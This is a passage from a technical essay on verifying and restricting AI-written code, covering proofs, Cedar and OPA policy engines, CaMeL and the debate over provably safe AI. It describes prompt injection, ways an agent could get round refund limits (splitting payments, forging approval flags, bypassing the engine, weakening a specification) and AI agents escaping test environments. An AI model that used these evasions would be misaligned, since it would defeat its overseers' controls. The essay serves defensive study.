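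None of these studies compared how many errors people find when reviewing a specification with how many they find when reviewing the corresponding program, so the supporters' claim remains plausible but untested. Livshits's objection is strongest when a customer with no training has to approve a new specification for every request. It is much weaker for general properties, such as never reading past the end of a list. Experts can write and test the specification for such a property once, and a checker can then apply it to thousands of programs without anyone having to approve it again.

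### Keeping proofs up to date

A proof applies to one version of a program. If the shop replaces its insertion method with a faster one, the specification stays the same but the old invariants no longer fit, and somebody has to find new ones. The proof can fail even when the program hasn't changed, because a new version of the solver may run out of time on a formula that the old version handled.

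Formal specifications and machine-checked proofs have historically taken too much labor for most software. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including time spent developing tools and methods.

Models could greatly reduce this work. DafnyBench tests whether a model can supply the missing annotations that Dafny needs to verify 782 existing programs, a task similar to repairing a proof after a change. The best model in June 2024 succeeded on 68% of the programs. In Bursuc and colleagues' test the following year, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 89%, and at least one of the models tested succeeded on each of about 96%. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also uses Dalek Bench, which asks a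 model to complete or repair Lean proofs inside an existing repository. This is closer to a maintenance team's work because the proofs depend on definitions and earlier results in other files.

An agent that repairs a failed proof must not be free to weaken the specification. Suppose the shop starts to refund delivery charges as well. A refund can then exceed the price of the goods, so the proof that it never does will correctly fail. The agent could remove the error by deleting the upper limit from the specification, and the checker would accept the result. The shop should therefore let the agent change programs and proofs but require a person to approve any change to the specification. That person would have to choose a new limit, such as the price plus the delivery charge.

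## Policy engines that decide what generated code may do

A proof about the shop's refund function doesn't cover a different program that requests the same payment. A policy engine checks each request, whichever program sends it. The payment service turns the request into structured data and passes it to the engine. The engine compares the data with written rules, without involving the language model, and returns permit or deny. The service makes the payment only if the engine permits it.

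Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA) are open-source examples of this approach. Cedar is a policy language from Amazon, with its own engine, for controlling who may do what in an application. OPA is a general-purpose engine that works with many cloud tools and uses rules written in a language called Rego.

### A refund rule in Cedar

Suppose the shop sets a stricter limit for its AI agent than for its staff. The agent may refund up to 100 euros, and a manager must approve anything above that:

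```cedar
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refunds",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 100 || context.managerApproved };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, the action is what they want to do, and the resource is what they want to do it to, in this case an order. The context holds other facts about the request. When the agent asks to refund 90 euros for order 1182, the payment service sends the engine roughly this:

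```json
{
  "principal": "Agent refunds",
  "action": "IssueRefund",
  "resource": "Order 1182",
  "context": {"amount": 90, "managerApproved": false}
}
```

The table traces this request and another for 350 euros.

| Check | 90 euros | 350 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Is the principal the refund agent? | yes | yes |
| Is the action a refund? | yes | yes |
| Is the amount at most 100? | yes | no |
| Has a manager approved it? | no, but not needed | no |
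| Does any permit rule apply? | yes | no |
| Decision | permit | deny |

Cedar refuses the 350 euros even though no rule forbids it, because Cedar denies every request that no rule permits. This is called default denial. If the agent's code tries to delete a customer, Cedar denies that too, although nobody thought to forbid it. With default permission, the shop would have to anticipate every harmful action. *Brain API* (2026), which tested another rule language on Cedar's published examples, calls reading Cedar policies with default permission a "silent and total inversion of intent".

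The shop can also write rules that forbid an action:

```cedar
forbid (principal, action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.amount > resource.pricePaid };
```

A forbid rule overrides every permit rule. If a manager approves 350 euros for an order that cost 300, Cedar denies the refund.

According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), the engine ignores any policy that causes an error. Ignoring a permit rule is harmless because it can only lead to a denial. But if an order record has no `pricePaid`, the engine ignores the forbid rule above, and the permit rule may let the refund through. A schema reduces this risk by listing the types of principals, actions and resources and the attributes each must have. Cedar's validator checks policies against the schema before use and would report a misspelling such as `pricePayed`, but the order data must also follow the schema.

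### Checking a whole set of rules

A rule that looks harmless can undo another one. Suppose the shop has given its human support staff broad permissions:

```cedar
permit (principal in Team::"support", action, resource);
```

If somebody later adds the refund agent to the support team, the agent will not need approval for any refund up to the price paid. Each rule makes sense by itself, so a reviewer reading them one at a time could easily miss the problem.

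Cedar's analysis tools can find it. They translate the whole set of policies into logical formulas and pass them to a solver, much as Dafny does with programs. The shop can ask whether any request satisfies all of these conditions at once:

permitted(request) ∧ principal = refund agent ∧ amount > 100 ∧ not managerApproved

If no such request exists, the limit holds for every amount, order and team membership. In this case the solver returns an example, such as a refund of 350 euros by an agent in the support team. The shop can then add a forbid rule that blocks the agent's refunds above 100 euros unless a manager has approved them. Forbid rules override permit rules, so no permit rule added later can remove the limit.

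The solver can also compare two versions of a policy set. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a to-do list application, where a rewritten policy was meant to stop interns from creating lists but also stopped them from viewing the lists they owned. The solver found a request that the old version permitted and the new one denied. A team could run the same comparison whenever a language model proposes a tidier set of rules.

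The analysis covers only the properties that someone chooses to check. The refund rule has no lower limit, so it permits a refund of −50 euros, which a payment service that doesn't check for negative amounts might treat as a charge to the customer. The solver would find this immediately if the shop used it to check whether any permitted amount is below zero.

A solver can check Cedar policies automatically because the language is restricted. Policies have no general loops and can't change anything. In the version that Cutler and colleagues describe, a policy can multiply a value only by a fixed number, so it can't express the equation with three cubes that makes loop-free programs hard to check. They report that the translation of policies into formulas for the solver is sound, complete and decidable, so the solver finds a counterexample exactly when there is one. In their tests on example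 applications, translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The translator is part of the trusted base. They proved important properties of Cedar's design in Lean and compared the real engine with the Lean version on many random inputs.

A language can be too limited, however. *Brain API* describes a simpler rule language that can only compare a field with a fixed value. This language could express the shop's limit of 100 euros but not the comparison with the price paid. It covered less than a quarter of the rules in Cedar's examples, mainly because those rules often compare the attributes of two entities.

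### Before deployment, at run time or in the prompt

Developers often describe servers, networks and databases in files, which tools such as Terraform then use to create them. This is called infrastructure as code, and language models now write much of it for some teams. Terraform can first produce a plan of everything it would create, and a policy engine such as OPA can check that plan before Terraform carries it out. A rule might forbid any database that is open to the internet. The check covers the whole configuration, but not what programs on the servers later do or what an administrator changes by hand.

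A run-time check examines each action just before it happens and can use facts that nobody knew when the code was written. *OpenKedge* (2026) gives the example of a Cedar rule that stops an agent from changing a record if a person edited the record within the last hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. The surrounding software supplies the time of the edit and the score in the request's context.

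A policy in the model's prompt doesn't shrink the set of actions the model is allowed to take. Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, whose contributors include staff of Amazon, Google and Meta, propose adding what they call codified policies to the text the model reads. They acknowledge that models may misinterpret such policies or comply only partly. In one example, the policy tells an email assistant not to modify or send emails, but an assistant with permission to send them still can. The same framework includes permission lists that software enforces outside the model, and removing the permission to send emails there would prevent the assistant from sending them.

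A team that already has its rules in a prompt can translate them into policies for an engine. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) uses a language model to write Cedar policies from an agent's instructions, tool definitions and company documents, a task similar to ARC's formalisation of written policies. Ordinary software builds the schema from the tool definitions. Another program checks each draft for syntax errors, names missing from the schema and contradictions, and the model revises the draft until it passes. These checks would not catch a wrong value, such as a limit of 1,000 euros instead of 100.

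### Model-written rules for infrastructure

ARPaCCino is a system that writes Rego rules from plain requests, checks Terraform plans against them and repairs the Terraform files. Romeo, Arena and colleagues (2025), in *ARPACCINO*, illustrate it with a request to allow only virtual machines with four processor cores. A shortened version of such a rule might be:

```rego
deny contains msg if {
  vm := input.planned_values.root_module.resources[_].values
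  vm.cpu[_].cores != 4
  msg := "each machine needs exactly 4 cores"
}
```

The rule looks through the machines in the plan and produces a message if any has the wrong number of cores. A plan with no messages passes, so the rule permits by default. If the plan has no entry for a machine's processor, the machine passes unchecked, because Rego has nothing to compare with 4 and the rule produces no message.

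Romeo and colleagues tested three models on five requests of increasing difficulty, all for the same Terraform configuration. They tested each model alone, with access to documentation, and in the full system, which adds tools that check the rules and report errors. The table shows how many of the five rules were valid Rego.

| Model | Alone | With documentation | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
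| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Documentation helped the two weaker models only when they also had error messages. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, needed neither, so current models can probably write simple rules like these without help.

Every valid rule also did what the request asked, but the full system relied on an outside expert for this. The expert reviews what each rule means and accepts or rejects it, because OPA can check only whether a rule is well-formed. Repairing the infrastructure was harder than writing the rules. Three requests required a change to the Terraform configuration, and GPT-4o made only one of these changes. The experiment used five requests and one configuration, so it shows that the approach can work but not how often it would work in a real company.

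### Permissions that compile but are too broad

A larger study shows why somebody has to review the meaning. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, describe four mistakes that a compiler can't detect. One is to drop a condition. Suppose the shop's policy is that customers may view their own orders, and a model writes:

```rego
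default allow := false

allow if {
  input.subject.role == "customer"
  input.action == "view"
  input.resource.type == "order"
}
```

The rule blocks visitors and any request to change an order, so it looks right in a quick test. But it lacks the line `input.resource.owner == input.subject.id`, so every customer can view every order. This is the same flaw as in the order page that never checks who the customer is, but now the flaw is in the component meant to prevent it.

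Another mistake is to give access to a whole role instead of one person, for example to all nurses instead of the patient's assigned nurse. Models also leave out prohibitions. Asked to stop interns from issuing refunds, a model may write only `default allow := false`. That denies everybody at first, but if someone later adds a rule that lets all staff issue refunds, interns can issue them too. Models also omit the default line. When no rule matches, OPA then returns no value instead of "false", and a payment service that blocks payments only when it receives "false" will make the payment.

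Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy tested a Claude model on 372 written access rules from an existing dataset. They compared a single prompt asking for Rego code with their own system, which had the model identify the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose, checked these against a list of valid terms, and then had the model write the code. The system returned compiler errors and style warnings to the model for up to three rounds of correction, and separately checked for missing conditions about ownership or status. A policy counted as correct if it compiled, passed a style checker, permitted a request it should permit and denied one it should deny.

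| | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all 372 rules | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Correct, 77 rules for which both wrote code | 74.0% | 90.9% |
| Prohibition present where needed | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Ownership condition present where needed | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Status condition present where needed | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Most of the difference in the top row comes from missing answers. The single prompt produced code for only 77 of the 372 rules. The full system rejected 166 because it couldn't identify a subject, action or resource in them, although the dataset's labels included all three. On the 77 shared rules, which give a better comparison of code quality, the advantage was 17 percentage points. The last three rows show an advantage in the same direction but cover very few rules.

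The tests are also less demanding than they seem, because the system generates them itself and adjusts them to fit the code. If the code permits a request that a test expects it to deny, the software changes the request until it breaks one of the code's conditions. Suppose a test has one customer ask for another's order. The faulty rule above permits this, so the software might replace the customer with a visitor, and the rule would then pass. This step is meant to fix badly written tests, but it can hide a rule that grants too much access. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to generate the tests independently and recommend human review where security is critical.

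### Policy checks as a training reward

Policy checks can also influence a model during training. Madan (2025), in *ArGen*, used this method to keep a small medical chatbot, based on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, from answering questions outside medicine. The checks are Python functions inspired by OPA rather than OPA rules, and they rely on another language model to judge how far an answer strays from medicine. Each answer earns

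reward = scope factor × (weighted sum of scores for safety, scope and helpfulness) + penalty

The scope factor is 1 for an answer that stays within medicine and 0 for a severe violation. A factor of 0 cancels all the answer's points for safety and helpfulness. The penalty subtracts up to one more point for serious violations.

On 100 difficult test questions, the share of answers with a scope violation fell from 34% to 4% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored them. The drop was almost the same when Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had also scored answers during training, scored them. Helpfulness fell by 7.4% in Claude's scores but rose by 7.8% in Gemini's. On 25 questions written to provoke violations, the share of answers with a violation fell from 44% to 16%.

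The explicit rules may not contribute much. When Madan trained a model without the policy penalties, its scope score stayed within 2% of the full version's. When he kept the penalties and removed the language model's scores, the scope score dropped by 11% or 17%, depending on the judge.

ArGen didn't write code, but like other training methods it leaves violations possible, and the remaining 4% would matter a lot if each violation were a payment. Madan proposes running the same checks on finished answers and blocking those that fail, which would restrict the output, but only as reliably as the model that judges the answers.

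### CaMeL and the origin of data

An attacker can hide instructions in emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. This is called prompt injection. A rule about amounts doesn't stop an attacker who asks for a permitted amount, so CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also tracks where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works.

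One language model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. For a request to refund the order in the latest customer email, the plan might be:

```python
email = read_latest_email()
order_id = ask_reader("Which order is this about?", email)
order = look_up_order(order_id)
issue_refund(order, order.price_paid)
```

A second model, called `ask_reader` in this example, reads the email but has no tools. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. The planning model never sees the email, so a hidden instruction to send the customer list abroad can't add a step to the plan.

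The email can still affect the data, for example by naming an expensive order that belongs to somebody else. CaMeL therefore labels each value with its sources and the people who may read it. `order_id` came from an email, so everything looked up with it also depends on that email. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the labels and permits or denies the call. A strict policy would deny this refund because an outsider chose the order. It would also deny an honest customer's refund unless a staff member confirmed the order number first.

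Follow-up studies show that this caution can also stop legitimate tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, without any attacks. It completed 49. At least 17 of the other 48 failed because CaMeL blocked them. Many of the rest failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted, a problem that stronger models would probably reduce. The researchers didn't run the same model without CaMeL, so their results don't show how many more tasks it would have completed without the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with its policy checks on and off. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. Every attack failed once the checks were on, but the paper describes the effect on ordinary tasks as a "utility collapse".

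CaMeL also has to keep its labels when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system, because one agent can treat another's untrusted data as trusted instructions. The researchers built a version that preserves the distinction between data and instructions when agents communicate. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately and 0.0% with the new version. The new version completed fewer tasks, but the loss tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest for the strongest ones.

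These results concern outside attackers, and the labels offer less protection against the planning model itself. CaMeLoT, for example, treats values written directly into the plan as trusted. If the planning model writes `issue_refund(order, 5000)` on its own initiative, no label marks the amount as suspicious, so the shop would still need its 100-euro limit.

### Ten refunds of 90 euros

Even that limit is easy to get around if the engine has no record of earlier requests. Suppose the agent asks for ten separate refunds of 90 euros, each for a different order. The engine correctly permits each one under the rule, and the shop pays out 900 euros without a manager's approval.

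To prevent this, the payment service can keep a running total and include it in the request's context:

```cedar
forbid (principal == Agent::"refunds", action == Action::"IssueRefund", resource)
when { context.refundedToday + context.amount > 100 && !context.managerApproved };
```

The engine permits the first refund and denies the second, which would bring the total to 180 euros. The service has to check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both be checked against a total of zero and both pass.

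The shop must also decide whether to total refunds by agent or by customer. A daily limit for the agent stops the ten refunds, but it also blocks the second honest customer of the day. A limit per customer avoids this, but an agent could spread its refunds over ten customers. A higher daily limit for the agent, say 2,000 euros, would let ordinary business continue and cap the daily loss at an amount the shop can afford.

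CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built for CaMeL, addresses part of this problem by checking the whole plan before it runs. Its rules can refer to the order of events, for example:

AG(refund → AX AG ¬refund)

This means no refund follows another on any path through the plan. A plan with ten refunds would fail the check before any money moved. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues expected this because they had designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. But the check covers only one plan at a time, so ten separate plans with one refund each would all pass.

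### Purposes and false facts

A rule applies to the request, not the reason for it. A 90-euro refund to a customer who returned a coat looks the same as one to an accomplice who returned nothing. Adding a field for the reason wouldn't help if the agent fills it in. The shop could instead require a warehouse record that the coat has arrived, which somebody other than the agent can confirm.

The engine also relies on the facts it receives being true. If the agent's own code sets `managerApproved` to true, Cedar applies the policy correctly and permits a refund of 350 euros that no manager has seen. The payment service should therefore look up the approval itself, in a system that the agent can't change, and do the same for the order number, the price and the running total. Each source of these facts is part of the trusted base.

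*The LLMbda Calculus* reports a related problem that remained in several data-tracking systems. In some tasks, the user tells the agent to make a payment using the details in a document. If an attacker has altered the document, the agent does exactly what the user asked but pays the wrong person. Tracking can show that the details came from the document, but not whether they are correct.

The Cedar rule has no effect if the agent can issue refunds without going through the engine. Setup mistakes can leave such a route open. In 2026, AI agents reached real systems because people had misconfigured the test environments meant to contain them. The shop can check for open routes by requesting an unapproved refund of 350 euros with the agent's credentials, through every route the agent's computer can reach. If any request succeeds, the shop has to close that route, because changing the Cedar rule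 won't block requests that bypass the engine.

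## Whether restrictions can replace trust in the model

Suppose the shop closes every route around its policy engine and looks up every fact the engine needs in systems that the agent can't change. It might then seem not to matter who wrote the refund code, because if a restriction lets through only acceptable programs, even a careless or hostile author can only pick an acceptable one. This reasoning is valid, but people disagree about whether anyone can build such a restriction for programs that do more than pay refunds.

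### Proofs from an untrusted author

The best-known statement of the strong claim is *Provably safe systems*, in which Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proof is the only way to guarantee control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly every task. Their reason is that even a superintelligent system can't prove a falsehood. A simple, trusted machine can check a safety proof "independent of the alignment status" of the AI that wrote it, whether or not that AI's aims match what people want.

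Tegmark and Omohundro's main tool is proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. The refund function would come with its proof, and the shop's computer would run it only if the proof passed a check. They want to build this check into hardware, so that powerful chips run only code that has a valid proof. They apply the idea to a terrorist group that uses AI to create and release a virus. The design software, the data centre, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the plan could fail at any of them.

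Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI find the algorithms and write the programs and proofs, while people, with AI assistance, keep control of the specifications. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which software extracted the addition method that a neural network had learned, rewrote it in Python and proved in Dafny that it works for all numbers. Unlike addition, "Don't drive humanity extinct" has no exact specification, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with easier requirements, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials.

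### World model, specification and verifier

Tegmark and Omohundro also contributed to a broader proposal by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

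Unlike ordinary program verification, this proposal requires a world model. A specification for a sorting program relates its output to its input, so the program can be proved correct without a description of the outside world. But the safety of a drug dose depends on what happens in the patient's body, so proving that a dose is safe requires a description of the body.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of guarantee. The verifier may prove that the system never breaks the specification, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it does. If neither proof is possible, the verifier may estimate such a limit with a method that becomes more accurate with more computation. The most demanding part of the definition is that the world model must cover all potential future effects relevant to the specification.

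They also rank specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The shop's refund limit would be at level 3 of 7, which covers handwritten rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise. A level 7 specification would encode everything people might want, in every context.

### Whether a smaller set is safer on average

Most restrictions come with no proof that every allowed program is acceptable. Their supporters can still make a weaker claim, that a smaller set of programs is safer on average. This is sometimes false. If a team rejects forbidden programs and draws new ones until it has enough, the share of harmful programs among those it accepts is

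P(harm | allowed) = P(harmful and allowed) / P(allowed)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, of which 20 (2%) are harmful, and a restriction allows 500 of them. The percentage of allowed programs that are harmful depends on how many of the 20 are among those 500.

| Harmful programs allowed | Harmful among the 500 allowed | Rate of harm | Harmful after redrawing to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 2 | 0.4% | 4 |
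| Half | 10 | 2% | 20 |
| All | 20 | 4% | 40 |

In the last row, the restriction halves the set of programs and doubles the rate of harm. If the team doesn't replace the rejected programs, the number of harmful programs can't rise, because the restriction only removes programs. That number stays at 20 in the last row, but the team has only half as many programs to use.

Rearranging the formula shows what makes the difference:

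P(harm | allowed) / P(harm) = P(allowed | harm) / P(allowed)

A restriction lowers the share of harmful programs among those that pass only if it blocks harmful programs more often than programs in general. If it blocks 99% of all programs and 99% of the harmful ones, that share does not change.

The case in the last row can easily occur in practice. A program has to run to do damage, so nearly all harmful programs compile. If half of a model's programs don't compile, those that pass a compiler check are about twice as likely to be harmful as the model's programs overall. The shop should still use a compiler, since it had no use for the broken programs. But it can't cite the compiler's rejections as evidence that the accepted programs are less dangerous.

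Counting harmful programs also ignores how much damage each one does. Suppose 19 of the 20 would cost the shop 100 euros each and the other a million. A restriction that blocks 18 of the 100-euro programs lowers the rate of harm to 0.4%, as in the first row, but it roughly doubles the average loss per accepted program, from about 1,000 euros to 2,000, because the million-euro program is now one of 500 accepted instead of one of 1,000.

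The calculation applies to rejecting and redrawing programs, but it may not apply to masking tokens, which can change the relative odds of the allowed programs. Zhang, Lu and Li reported in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (June 2026) that forcing output into a code grammar can weaken a model's refusal of malicious requests. A team therefore needs to measure the rate of harm with the restriction switched on.

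### An author who searches for harm

An average is useful when the author picks programs without regard to the harm they do. A hostile author picks the most harmful program available. If h(w) is the harm that program w would do, the two cases are:

- Average author: the sum of P(w | allowed) × h(w) over all allowed programs
- Searching author: the largest h(w) among all allowed programs

Removing programs can raise the average harm of those that remain, as the table shows, but not the maximum. It lowers the maximum only if it removes all of the worst programs. If one allowed program in a billion is ruinous, an author who can find it by searching does as much damage as if half of them were.

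Consider a small language for trading shares. It has no loops and no access to files or the network, and it can't borrow money or sell shares it doesn't own. A model writes:

```text
hold at most 100 shares
when price rises 1 euro: buy 100 shares
when price falls 1 euro: sell 100 shares
```

Suppose the price swings between 100 and 101 euros 200 times a day. The program buys at 101 and sells at 100, so it loses 100 euros on every swing and 20,000 euros a day. If the model had swapped `buy` and `sell`, the program would have earned 20,000 euros, ignoring fees. But if the price climbs steadily from 100 to 150 euros, the original program gains 4,900 euros, and the swapped version never buys anything. The language's designers therefore can't ban the original program to prevent such losses without also banning a reasonable strategy for a rising market.

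A model can write dangerous code without being malicious. Suppose an agent writes 500 trading programs and keeps the one that would have earned the most on last year's prices. If each program has a 0.4% chance of being a reckless gamble, and such gambles would have earned the most last year, the agent has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰) of picking one. Any process that generates many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score can make a rare fault likely in the candidate it keeps.

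The owner can limit the loss without predicting prices by giving the program a separate account with 12,000 euros. If the broker enforces the account's limits, no program in the language can lose more than that, whatever the market does. The owner therefore doesn't need to trust the model to prevent this one kind of harm. But the limit doesn't make the program profitable, and it doesn't prevent losses to other people, such as when the program's orders move the price against them.

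### Harm that software can't read off

A computer can look up the loss from a trading account, but most of the dangers that Tegmark and Omohundro describe involve bodies, machines and societies. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so they guarantee nothing about the physical world beyond what a model of it captures. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's own software wouldn't make it fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

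Dickson's main example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't produce anything harmful. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its initial state. Researchers at Google needed years to map a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson expects AI to help write proofs but sees little sign that it will soon supply such models and data.

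Even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one in the laboratory. A buyer can check the proof's logic on any computer, but might have to take the machine apart to find out whether its wiring matches the proof. Customers can't check this for a chatbot that runs on a company's servers. Dickson concludes that such proofs would require continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept.

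An older objection, which *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is that a proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. This seems less concerning than Dickson's point about data. Omohundro replies, in comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. But nobody can learn the state of a particular body from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that can't be deduced from physics alone.

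### Harmless steps towards a harmful result

Another commenter in the same discussion shows that the difficulty arises even when only software is involved. A proof can establish that a program follows its own specification and that attackers can't make it do otherwise. It is much harder to prove that the program won't damage somebody else's system. Suppose the shop's program is allowed to send ordinary queries to a supplier's database. Although each query is harmless by itself, a particular sequence might trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would have to cover the code of the supplier's server and of every other system the program can reach. Forbidding all outside effects would solve the problem, but the shop could no longer order anything.

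Misuse can be hard to distinguish from legitimate use. For example, a shop's refund might go to an accomplice who returned nothing, though the shop could check the refund against a warehouse record. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, but no similar record exists for checking whether advice is harmful. They acknowledge that the specification would need a very detailed world model, and that people disagree about what counts as harm in borderline cases.

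Later critics disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes formal verification and values having a range of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, considers the limits fundamental, not just practical. Young argues in part that even simplified forms of a system verifying the meaning of its own output are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves them quickly in every case. This is a weak objection to the proposals above, because solvers handle many NP-complete problems well in practice, and a checker that receives a finished proof doesn't have to search for one.

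### Narrow domains

Critics of Dickson often reply that he objects to a task nobody needs to perform. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* points out that the proposals include DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and that this guarantee doesn't require simulating a human body. The machine could compare each order with a list, much as PackMonitor compares package names with a registry.

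Blocking only the items on a list is much more practical, but it guarantees less, because the machine may still make something dangerous that isn't listed. Dickson had reason to criticise the broader version, since Tegmark and Omohundro did write that design software should refuse any design not "provably safe for humans". A company that adopts the narrower version has to advertise only that its machines can't make the listed items.

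Omohundro accepts most of Dickson's specific points but draws a different conclusion. Rice's theorem and similar results apply to arbitrary programs, but he wants engineers to design systems from the start to be easy to verify. He also describes a more limited aim of protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI. For example, people would prove that a device never reveals its cryptographic keys to a specified class of attacker, without having to prove anything about the attacker's mind.

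Another commenter objects that a hostile AI could avoid the protected infrastructure and build its own in a hidden location. Omohundro calls this problem "potentially huge" and says that his long-term designs require all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. The shop can block every route to one bank account, but blocking every route to every powerful computer in the world would require political agreement, which a proof cannot provide.

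### Probabilistic bounds

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the charge that world models are incomplete by including the uncertainty in the guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that a system meets its specification for n steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

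(1 − ε)ⁿ

A trading program that acts once a minute takes roughly 98,000 steps a year. If ε is one in a million, the probability that the program stays within its limits all year is at least about 91%. If ε is one in 10,000, that lower bound falls to about 0.006%, which is too low to be useful. Long-running systems therefore need extremely accurate models or frequent fresh starts.

The bound also requires ε to hold for whatever actions the system chooses. An owner might estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with past prices, but if the author searches for situations in which the model is wrong, errors will be more common among its chosen actions than they were in the past. Combining checks has a similar problem. Two independent checks that each miss one harmful program in 100 will together miss one in 10,000, but a hostile author can look for programs that pass both.

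Because people are especially hard to predict, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model list everything a person might do, rather than predict what they will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in every case. The refund limit already works this way, because it holds whatever a customer does. For a chatbot, the list would have to include readers who misuse what they learn, and a chatbot that is safe with all of them could say very little.

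They offer two more general replies. The first is that an AI can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models of the world are possible. This is reasonable, but an attacker needs an accurate model of only one plan that works, while the defender's model has to cover every such plan. The second is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it doesn't show that they are accurate enough to replace trust.

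Some of the disagreement is about the word "guarantee". Dickson compares the proposals to the models that engineers use for bridges, which produce estimates, and says that advocates mostly hope for failure rates of zero. This fits Tegmark and Omohundro better than Dalrymple and colleagues, whose definition allows a bound above zero. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as a success because better theory reduced the collapse rate from about a quarter in the first decade, for bridges built in the 1870s, to below 0.4% per decade. A well-supported bound of that kind for an AI system would be a great improvement over having none, but the system's owner would still have to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and 0.4% is far too high for a catastrophe.

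### What became of Safeguarded AI

The most ambitious attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The original plan, from early 2024, was to build a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act in a critical domain only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. According to an archived call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme's success depends on showing that the gatekeeper works in a safety-critical domain. The University of Oxford (2025) announced two of the funded projects in April, one of which would use safety benchmarks to check AI systems that manage business processes.

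ARIA changed the plan before anyone could complete that test. In November 2025, it cancelled an £18 million effort to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems. The programme had aimed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than an open chat service, but ARIA concluded that developers were already making high-risk models openly available.

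*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on tools that help AI agents write verified software, starting with cybersecurity, and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects, whose targets range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

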